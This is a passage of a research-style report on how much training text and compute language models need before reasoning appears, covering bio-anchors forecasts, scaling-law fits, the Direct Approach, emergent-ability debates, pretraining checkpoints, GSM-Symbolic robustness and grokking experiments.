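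Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the same blog, considers too late. She predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. Her main mistake was assuming better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch's later data put the gain at 200%. Combined with growth in computing power, that gain makes training runs 10.7 times more effective each year, compared with the 3.6 times she expected. If GPT-3's compute had grown at Epoch's rates for six years, a training run would now use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods (own arithmetic). The second figure is at the top of Finnveden's range but still well below the compute Cotra estimated for brain-sized networks.

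Models nevertheless reason at this scale. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they can do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. This doesn't refute Cotra's threshold, which was for a much larger achievement, but it makes her figures of little use as a minimum for reasoning. Her figures have still remained in use longer than her predicted date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that two later forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, estimated the required training compute by the same method.

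### How much loss is left to remove?

In July 2022 nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications*, which used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to split the predicted loss of well-known models into three terms. He concluded that a shortage of text, not model size, was now holding the models back. He offered no threshold for any ability. By the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94 nats, slightly worse than Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

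Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the loss due to limited text as B/D^b, where D is the number of training tokens, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For 300 billion tokens, this is about 410.7/1,635, or 0.25 nats. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from the original paper and got B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The table applies both fits (own arithmetic) to GPT-3's corpus, Llama 3's corpus and 300 trillion tokens, roughly the usable stock in Epoch's forecast of when text will run out.

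| Training tokens | Loss due to limited text, 2022 fit (nats) | Loss due to limited text, 2024 refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 0.251 | 0.132 |
| 15 trillion | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| 300 trillion | 0.036 | 0.011 |

In both fits, going from 300 billion to 15 trillion tokens removes most of the loss due to limited text. The fits differ on how much remains because the refit raises the irreducible loss, or floor, from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. For an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens, they predict almost the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.95 nats, but differ on how much of it more text could remove. The 0.13-nat gap between the two floors is larger than the entire loss due to limited text at 15 trillion tokens, and nobody can measure the floor directly.

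Much may remain to be learned even when the remaining loss is small. Under the refit, more text could still reduce the loss by 0.011 nats per token, or about 0.004 bits per character, after 300 trillion tokens. That is nearly forty times Gwern's upper estimate of the loss added by an argument straying from its conclusion. It could come from dozens of failures of that kind, or entirely from obscure surnames and telephone numbers. The formula cannot identify which abilities that loss reflects.

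The blogger dynomight tried to identify these thresholds in *First principles on AI scaling* (2023), using BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Some of the tasks require reasoning, such as checking a proof by induction or working out whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Few developers published comparable losses, so dynomight could fit a curve to only three models that shared a training set. On this curve, a model with almost no reducible loss would score above 90%, compared with around 80% for people. Reducing the loss that far would take 10^15 tokens, perhaps more, and up to 10^30 FLOP.

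dynomight warns readers in capital letters not to trust the graph, with good reason. At 10^15 tokens the 2022 fit leaves 0.026 nats of loss due to limited text. The refit reaches the same value at about 26 trillion tokens, nearly forty times fewer (own arithmetic, and the curve relating loss to BIG-bench scores would shift too). A modest change in a fitted exponent is therefore enough to move the threshold from far beyond the usable supply to well within it. Cagnetta and colleagues say that before their own work, no theory could predict these exponents for any modern language model trained on natural language, so forecasters had only the fits to go on. No developer is known to have trained on anything near 10^15 tokens, and models have become much better at reasoning without it.

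### How long could a model fool a judge?

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, interpret the loss without using test scores. Their method, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, estimates from the loss how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell that a person did not write it. They argue that if the expert would have to read more than the length of a scientific paper, the model can probably write one.

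Their derivation starts by splitting the loss in two:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p is the true probability of each next token in human text, and q is the model's. The first term on the right is the irreducible loss, E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It equals the reducible loss, A/N^a + B/D^b.

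Now suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text that could equally well be human or machine-written. With each token, the judge compares how likely it was under p and under q, and adjusts the odds accordingly. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by the divergence in the right direction. If the divergence is 0.25 nats, a token provides 0.25 nats of evidence. (For the approximation to work on language, where each token depends on earlier ones, they assume that its statistics are stable over long stretches.)

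The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are nine to one and their natural logarithm is 2.20. One time in ten the judge is confident of the wrong answer, so the average evidence at the stopping point is 0.8 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. The number of tokens an ideal judge needs is therefore about 1.76 divided by the divergence per token. For Chinchilla, with a predicted reducible loss of 0.247 nats per token, that is about seven tokens (own arithmetic).

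No human judge is that good. People don't know the exact probabilities, and they miss most of the small differences. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor s, the number of times more text a person needs than the ideal judge. The length of text at which an expert can catch the model is then

$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{A/N^a + B/D^b}$$

If a person needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell Chinchilla's writing from a human's, Chinchilla can go undetected for about 360 tokens, which is less than a page. To go undetected for ten times as long, a model would need a tenth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. By the 2022 scaling-law constants, it would have to train on about 3,700 times as much text to get there (own arithmetic).

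The threshold depends on the values chosen for k and s. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the guesses of Epoch's staff. For transformative AI, this gave a 70% chance that k lies between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens and a 70% chance that s lies between about 10 and 289, with the remaining 30% split evenly above and below each range. The middle values are about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53. With these, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.0045 nats, which takes 10^35 FLOP and about 5 × 10^18 tokens (own arithmetic), or some 18,000 petabytes of plain text. With the 2024 refit, the same k and s require 3 × 10^32 FLOP and about 2 × 10^16 tokens, or 90 petabytes.

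Barnett and Besiroglu treat this as an upper bound because being indistinguishable from a competent person is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A program can play excellent Go in a style no human would use. Similarly, a model could write sound proofs that the judge can still tell from a person's by their punctuation or choice of adjectives. To pass as human, it has to reproduce every human habit that the judge might notice, and much of the extra training goes towards habits irrelevant to the task. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program would presumably play about as well as one, since most games are over before then. Programs that play well without resembling a grandmaster may need far less training.

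The bound is soft because it assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. The forecasters' first distribution gave some probability to transformative AI at levels of compute that developers had already reached. Since transformative AI had not arrived, the forecasters had to adjust the distribution. They proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for identifying its source quickly and with well-judged confidence.

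In public debate, people easily came to treat the upper bound as a requirement. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic assumes that training a model to write a scientific paper takes 10^35 FLOP, and concludes that developers have 100,000 times too little data. Gwern had raised the same doubt without giving a number. The believer answers that most web text is irrelevant to the abilities people want, and that predicting it is a poor way to train them. The believer takes the progress made despite this as a sign that better data would help a lot. Patel gave 70% odds that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to human-level AI by 2040, but thought the models were in serious trouble if they could not learn from data they generated themselves.

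### From loss to ability

All of these forecasts except Cotra's start from similar loss curves, but their thresholds are far apart. They differ mainly in how they predict an ability from the loss.

| Forecast | Tokens | FLOP | What the threshold is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 10^12 | 10^24 | nothing reliable left to learn from text |
| Finnveden | 6 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29 | near-optimal scores on GPT-3's tests |
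| Cotra, with a one-second horizon | 5 × 10^14 | 10^30 | transformative AI |
| *First principles on AI scaling* | 10^15 | up to 10^30 | above 90% on BIG-bench |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, middle values | 5 × 10^18 | 10^35 | about 21,000 tokens that an expert can't tell from human text |

The token figures for Finnveden, Cotra, and Barnett and Besiroglu are own arithmetic.

Each way of making this step has a weakness. Finnveden's requires that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text while the other is large and trained on little. He was happy to assume this, but it may fail for reasoning in particular if larger models retain rare skills better, as Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest. Cotra assumes that a network needs about as much processing power as a brain to do what a brain does. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a judge's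 slowdown is the same for every kind of difference, but a reader may spot an invented fact at once and miss a gap in a proof.

The loss is also a poor starting point. Kaplan and colleagues point out that adding a random string to every text would raise the loss by a constant, but a model's distance from the new lowest possible loss would still be a meaningful measure of its performance. The raw loss therefore means little until we know how much of it is noise. It also depends on the corpus, since, as dynomight notes, a model trained on garbage can get a low loss by predicting garbage. Skills that text rarely requires hardly change the average, so two models could have the same loss to three decimal places even if only one can follow an argument.

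One defence of these forecasts is that even a very loose upper bound is informative. Gwern and nostalgebraist had both worried about factors as large as 10^100. If the scaling law holds, the bound is 10^35 FLOP, about 12 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, which is out of reach for now but not absurd. Explicit numbers also let people find the mistake afterwards. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations.

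An upper bound on the text needed, though, shows that enough exists only if it is lower than the amount available. Barnett and Besiroglu's ranges are too wide to establish whether it is. If the judge is 289 times slower than ideal and the text is 3,100 tokens long, the threshold is about 12 trillion tokens, less than Llama 3's corpus, so developers would already have enough text. If the judge is only 10 times slower and the text is 142,000 tokens long, the threshold is more than 10^24 tokens, or billions of petabytes (own arithmetic from the 2022 constants). That result would leave the question open, because a model may learn to reason long before it can pass for human over the length of a book.

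## At what scale did reasoning appear in real models?

The most direct way to find a data threshold is to train models on different amounts of text and test each one. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) did this in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* with RoBERTa, a model that learns by guessing hidden words in a sentence. They tested 12 models trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, along with the standard RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion.

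Models needed little text to learn grammar. When they had to choose between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, those trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of people, and training on 300 times as much text raised accuracy by only 6 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect features of grammar and meaning in the models' internal states. On average across ten such tasks, models achieved 90% of the possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words. The clearest exception was the Winograd task, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on it rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

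The researchers then trained each model further on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. One task, RTE, asks whether one statement follows from another, as ANLI does. On most of the five tasks, scores improved fastest after the first billion words. With one possible exception, they showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion words (about 40 billion tokens, own arithmetic).

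Above a billion words, however, the comparison depends on a single model. Its corpus included news and web pages, which the smaller corpora lacked, so the kind of text may explain part of its advantage. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found another change in the same interval. RoBERTa models began to favour linguistic features when generalising only after somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, although they had learned the features from much less text.

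### The first arithmetic and word problems

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of examples, several of which involve reasoning. Some depend on chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper counts these as emerging at the scale where writing the steps starts to work better than answering directly.

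| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 300 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 300 billion |
| Gain from chain of thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 320 billion |
| Gain from chain of thought on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step questions | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 780 billion |
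| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 770 billion |

The token counts are own arithmetic, from six FLOP per parameter per token.

All versions of GPT-3 trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version could do three-digit addition, while smaller versions failed. The obstacle for this task was therefore the size of the model, and 300 billion tokens were enough for a larger one to learn it. Wei and colleagues left the amount of text out of their charts because many developers keep it fixed across a model family.

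Wei and colleagues warn that better data or training could lower these thresholds. They put GPT-3's threshold on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, at 175 billion parameters. Meta's LLaMA-13B later beat GPT-3 on that exam with a thirteenth of the parameters and less compute, after training on more tokens and better-filtered text. To some extent, developers can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text.

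The last row of the table is also relevant to Gwern's worry that the architecture might be wrong. GPT-3 had failed the test of word meanings, and Brown and colleagues suggested that this might be because of its architecture or because it predicted only from left to right. PaLM shared both features and passed the test at 540 billion parameters.

### Did the scoring create the jumps?

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability r, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. Then

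$$\text{chance of a fully correct answer} = r^n \qquad \text{average number of wrong steps} = n(1-r)$$

An all-or-nothing score follows the first formula, and a score that gives partial credit follows the second. The two scores behave very differently on a 20-step problem (own arithmetic).

| Chance of getting each step right | Problems solved | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
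| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

A model that gets 80% of steps right looks almost incapable of solving problems with many steps, although it already has most of the skill. Going from 80% to 95% cuts the error rate per step from 20% to 5%. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of text raised to the power 0.3, this improvement takes about 100 times as much text (own arithmetic). On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, this gradual change can look like a jump.

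Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, solved some of them. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct multiple-choice option first.

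All-or-nothing scoring is still appropriate for some purposes, such as checking proofs, where one invalid step makes the proof invalid. But if the chance of getting each step right rises smoothly, a flat score in small models is poor evidence that text contains too little signal for them to learn from. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They found that small models' loss on six BIG-bench tasks fell while their scores stayed near chance, but argued that scoring only the final answer doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly.

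*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defended the idea of thresholds by plotting scores against loss instead of size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them every 43 billion tokens. On most tests, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K (a set of primary-school maths word problems) and Chinese counterparts of both, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then improved. None of 28 smaller training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, got clearly above chance on these four tests.

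Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two continuous measures: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. A model that always gives each of four options the same probability has a Brier score of 0.75. The Brier score improved before the threshold only because the models became less confident in their wrong guesses, and it got no better than 0.75.

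Part of this threshold may come from the format of the exam. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. When the models had to answer MMLU questions with a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in their loss. When the researchers scored the letter together with the full text of the option, scale explained 61%, and the best accuracy hardly changed (from 82.0% to 81.3%). They could then predict loss from compute and accuracy from loss, and the second relationship held for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which they had not used in the fit. But Du and colleagues saw no threshold on RACE, a reading test in a similar multiple-choice format, and they attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions.

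The dispute remains open for multi-step reasoning. GSM8K is not multiple choice, so that format cannot explain its threshold. But it gives credit only for the right final number, which might explain the threshold, and Du and colleagues did not rescore it with a continuous measure to check.

They also found that models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, which supports the assumption behind Finnveden's forecast. But a loss of 2.2 nats isn't a general threshold for reasoning, because the figure depends on their corpus and how they split it into tokens.

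### The role of chance

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes may partly reflect luck. A model's parameters start at random values, which depend on a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with hundreds of different seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models either succeeded or failed, with few in between. The probability of success rose gradually with size. As size increased, scores jumped with some seeds and rose steadily with others.

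The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the only cause. They found something similar in real language models when they reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values, then trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 copies with half a billion parameters learned to answer in the required format and others scored almost zero. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned it. This experiment mostly measured whether a model recovered the exam format, so it provides little evidence about how reasoning first develops.

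Chance also affects how much text a model needs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The ability to repeat a sequence appeared at very different points in training depending on the seed. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and never appeared in some of the smallest.

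In each case, the ability appeared when several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, learned the right pattern. Baherwani and colleagues transferred those patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, which was enough to produce the ability early. Copying a sequence is much simpler than reasoning, but if reasoning behaves the same way, its data threshold is a probability distribution over token counts, and a single training run gives only one sample from it.

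### When scores rise during training

Checkpoints from recent models cover trillions of training tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports scores for 54 checkpoints from the general pretraining of a model designed for maths and web search. The table averages five checkpoints at each stage.

| Test | First five, starting at 0.04 trillion tokens | Around 1 trillion | Around 2.5 trillion | Last five, ending at 4.19 trillion |
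|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| GSM-Symbolic (altered versions of GSM8K problems) | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 25.0% | 56.1% | 69.7% | 75.9% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.7% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 69.0% |

The model made more than half of its improvement on GSM8K by about 1 trillion tokens and nearly all of it by 2.5 trillion (own arithmetic). It was trained on less than a third as much text as Llama 3. It did much better after a trillion tokens than Du and colleagues' smaller models did after half a trillion. The two projects differed in more than the amount of text, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, but it is hard to explain if word problems become learnable at a fixed number of tokens.

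Sometimes a small amount of different text is followed by a larger gain than trillions of tokens of ordinary text had produced. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, part of the open OLMo family, was trained in two stages, first on 3.90 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and then on about 150 billion more from a selected mixture richer in science, maths and high-quality text. In *How2Everything* (2026), its score on writing how-to procedures was 4.7 after about 390 billion tokens, 8.8 after 3.1 trillion and 10.4 at the end of the first stage (token counts calculated for this report from the training steps). After the second stage, the score was 22.3.

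The version with 1 billion parameters improved even more in relative terms, from 1.6 to 6.4. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the size of the model's first training stage as 4.0 trillion tokens and the data for its second as about 51 billion. That addition is too small for quantity alone to explain the improvement.

The new mixture is the most likely cause, but the developers also gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to zero during the second stage. This can improve a model by itself. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) provides a partial check, using a test of learning from examples in the prompt. In one second-stage run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts on which it ranked the correct form first rose from 53% to 64% within 5 billion tokens. The learning rate had fallen by only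 about a tenth by then (own arithmetic), which suggests that the new mixture mattered more. However, the score dropped back to 55% at 17 billion tokens before recovering, so a difference of this size between two checkpoints is weak evidence.

Late-stage data can also make test scores harder to interpret. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's second-stage mixture contained 10.7 billion tokens of maths, including the training problems from GSM8K. A later rise on GSM8K would therefore partly reflect practice on very similar problems. The corresponding stage of the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), used more maths data, with about 19 billion tokens of synthetic maths out of 100 billion (own arithmetic).

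More training does not always improve a model's ability to generalise. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and finds that the one trained on 4.5 trillion tokens generalised consistently better than the one trained on 4.9 trillion. In Apertus, another open model family, checkpoints alternated between following patterns memorised in training and following the examples in the prompt.

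### Does reasoning need text or parameters?

Wei and colleagues' examples suggest that reasoning depends on model size, while the checkpoints show it improving as models train on more text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each level, they found the model size with the lowest loss on factual questions and the size with the lowest loss on code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

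Compared with the model that minimised overall loss, the best model for knowledge was larger and trained on less text, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to memorise them.

Their usual corpus contained about 58% knowledge-rich documents and only 20% code, so code might have needed more text just because it was scarce. To check this, they varied both shares at the lowest level of compute. As the share of code rose, the best model size for code increased, so scarcity explained part of the effect. But when code and knowledge had equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code.

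If reasoning behaves like code, a shortage of text would affect it sooner than it affects factual knowledge. That would support Gwern's doubt, but the same experiment shows a remedy. Increasing the share of code lowered the loss on code more than moving up to the next level of compute did.

The result may not apply to large models, because the largest runs used about an eighth of the compute at which GPT-3 first managed three-digit addition (own arithmetic). Code is also an imperfect proxy for reasoning, because it contains library names and conventions that a model has to memorise. The result is in some tension with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities. If code and knowledge favour different model sizes, a small model trained on a lot of text should be slightly better at code than a large model with the same overall loss. Du and colleagues did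 not include code tests, and the difference may be too small to see in their charts.

### Do the scores measure reasoning?

A model could do well on GSM8K by remembering similar problems, and its 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems are easy to find online. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times, keeping the steps needed to solve each problem the same. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the upper end of the range of scores on the 50 altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding steps lowered them further.

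Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark about the size of some of the fruit in a problem about counting fruit. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suggest that models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model that had only memorised answers would fail almost every problem with new numbers, yet most models lost only part of their score. GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did almost as well on the plain altered problems as on the originals. The results are good evidence that familiarity had inflated some GSM8K scores. They also show that many models in 2024 had trouble ignoring irrelevant information, which is a real weakness in reasoning, but a model can have it and still be able to reason.

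Scores on the altered problems also rise during pretraining. In *ZGCM-1*'s checkpoints they rose from 1.2% to 64%, and were still rising after scores on the original problems had levelled off. The averages are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests a sample of only about 50 problems, so the small final lead over GSM8K may be noise, but the overall rise is far too large to be. Small open models do worse on altered problems than on the originals, even after further training. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 52.9% of GSM-Symbolic problems before additional training on worked reasoning and 70.7% afterwards. A method that focused on the logical relationships in each problem raised this to 79.6%.

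Irrelevant clauses now seem to do less damage. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares tempting but useless clauses with neutral filler. The useless clauses lowered accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points (own arithmetic). Filler containing a number lowered it by 5 to 7 points, and filler without a number had no measurable effect. This suggests that the extra length did no harm and that much of the drop came from the presence of a number the model might use.

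*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems. Stronger models coped with most changes of wording and format, but they often tried to answer questions with impossible premises instead of pointing out the flaw.

On harder problems, results vary widely between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, and some open models failed every problem under certain alterations. All the models handled substituted words fairly well, but the open ones did worst when the alteration distorted the syntax or visual layout, so some failures may come from difficulty reading the problem. Developers had also trained such models with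 reinforcement learning after pretraining, so these results cannot show how much reasoning a model learns from text alone.

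## How many examples does a model need to learn a rule?

When a model trained on the web solves a problem, its training text may have included a nearly identical one. Researchers can rule this out by writing a program that generates all the training text. They then know every example the model was trained on and can count how many it needed to learn a rule. The models in these experiments are small and the tasks are artificial.

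A model can fit its training examples by memorising them or by learning the rule behind them. For example, a model trained on half of the 144 entries in a 12-by-12 multiplication table could store 72 separate answers or learn to multiply. It would score perfectly on those 72 entries either way, so only the other 72 show whether it can multiply.

Sometimes a model memorises its training examples first and learns the rule much later. Its score on new examples stays low long after it has fitted the training set, and then climbs. Researchers call this grokking, which Power and colleagues first observed on small algorithmic tasks.

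### Chaining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked for grokking in reasoning about facts. They made up 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts relating one entity to another, in the style of "Barack's wife is Michelle". Combined with the fact that Michelle was born in 1964, this implies that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They trained a model on all the stated facts and some of the inferred ones, then tested it on inferred facts they had left out. The model had to answer at once, without first writing the name that links the two facts.

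In one run, the training set held 7.2 inferred facts for each stated fact available for chaining, or about 310,000 examples in all. After 14,000 training steps the model got over 99% of them right, but it had never scored above 9.2% on new examples. It took about 50 times as many steps to become almost perfect on those. That is more than 1,100 passes through the data, compared with about 23 to memorise the training examples (own arithmetic). If training had stopped when the training score levelled off, the model would have seemed unable to chain facts.

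How long the model took to learn the rule depended on the ratio of inferred to stated facts, which Wang and colleagues call φ. At a ratio of 18, the model scored 96.7% on new inferences before it had finished fitting the training set. Enlarging the training set by adding entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten the time needed to learn the rule relative to the time needed to memorise the training set.

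They explain this by counting what the model has to store. If there are A stated facts, then

$$\text{memorising: } (1+\varphi)A \text{ facts} \qquad \text{chaining: at most } 2A \text{ facts}$$

At a ratio of 7.2, memorising takes at least four times as much storage as using the rule. Training usually includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours solutions that need less storage. With stronger weight decay, the model learned the rule sooner. Enlarging the training set at the same ratio increases the storage needed for both in proportion, so it gives the rule no extra advantage.

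The model never learned a fully general rule for chaining facts. The researchers had kept 5% of the stated facts out of every inference in the training set, and after 2 million training steps the model still could not chain two of these facts. Examining its layers suggested why. The lower layers looked up the first fact (the wife is Michelle) and the upper layers looked up the second (Michelle's year of birth). Facts that had never come second in a training inference were missing from the upper layers.

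On a different task, which was to compare two entities' ages or other attributes, the model did generalise to facts it had never used in a comparison. It retrieved both values in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed to store each fact only once.

This limit applies to reasoning within a single prediction. A model that writes "Michelle" before it answers can do the second step as another ordinary look-up, starting again from the lower layers.

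### How many different tasks?

Chaining facts is a single rule, but a model trained on the web needs to handle tasks that its corpus never contained. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many tasks a model must be trained on before it can solve new ones from examples in its prompt (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*).

Each task was a hidden list *w* of eight numbers. An example consisted of eight random numbers *x* and an answer *y*, found by multiplying each number in *x* by its counterpart in *w*, adding the results and including a little random noise. The prompt gave up to 16 examples of the same task, and the model had to predict each answer from the examples before it. There are two good ways to estimate *w*:

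$$\hat w_{\text{stored}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The first formula averages the training tasks *w*_i and gives more weight to those that fit the prompt. *S*_i is the total squared error of task *i* on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weighted average gives the best possible predictions on the training tasks but can be badly wrong on any other task. The second formula, ridge regression, uses only the examples in the prompt (*X* and *y*; *I* is the identity matrix), so it works for new tasks too.

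With up to about 64 training tasks, the model's predictions closely matched the first formula. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues gave models more training on the same set of tasks to find the turning point, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below it, the extra training made the model worse at new tasks, because its predictions drifted back towards the tasks it had stored. Above it, the extra training made the model better at new tasks. Quadrupling the training time of a smaller model did not move its turning point, so the models below it weren't simply undertrained.

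The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of *w* doubled, from about 2^14 tasks for 8 numbers to 2^16 for 32. But the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities rises exponentially with length, so a model needs to practise only a tiny sample of them.

Smaller models had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because they have less room to memorise. Huang and colleagues found that larger models retain rare skills better. A larger model may therefore need more variety to stop it memorising, but fewer further examples to retain what it has learned.

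### Problems longer than any in training

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied longer chains of reasoning using a program that generates school maths problems. A typical problem defines the number of backpacks in each film studio in terms of other quantities, with the sentences in random order, and the model must find one total. Each problem in the training text comes with a worked solution. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so that large numbers don't cause mistakes.

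Problems with 21 operations, the longest in the harder training set, have at least 90 trillion different solution templates, not counting differences in numbers and names. The model, a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters, could not have stored them all, since there were 900,000 for each parameter (own arithmetic). The researchers reserved about a quarter of the templates for testing. The model solved 99% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on. It still solved about 80% of the hardest of the longer problems, which had up to 32 operations.

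The solutions in the training text listed only the necessary calculations and never explained how to choose them. The model still learned to choose them, and almost always left out unnecessary ones. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its internal states and found that it had identified the quantities it would need before it wrote the first step. A model can therefore learn some planning that its training text leaves out, at least when examples are abundant and the text shows the steps.

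Depth also mattered. A network with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters. If small models fail at long problems, the cause may be too few layers, which more text would not fix.

### Training on logic alone

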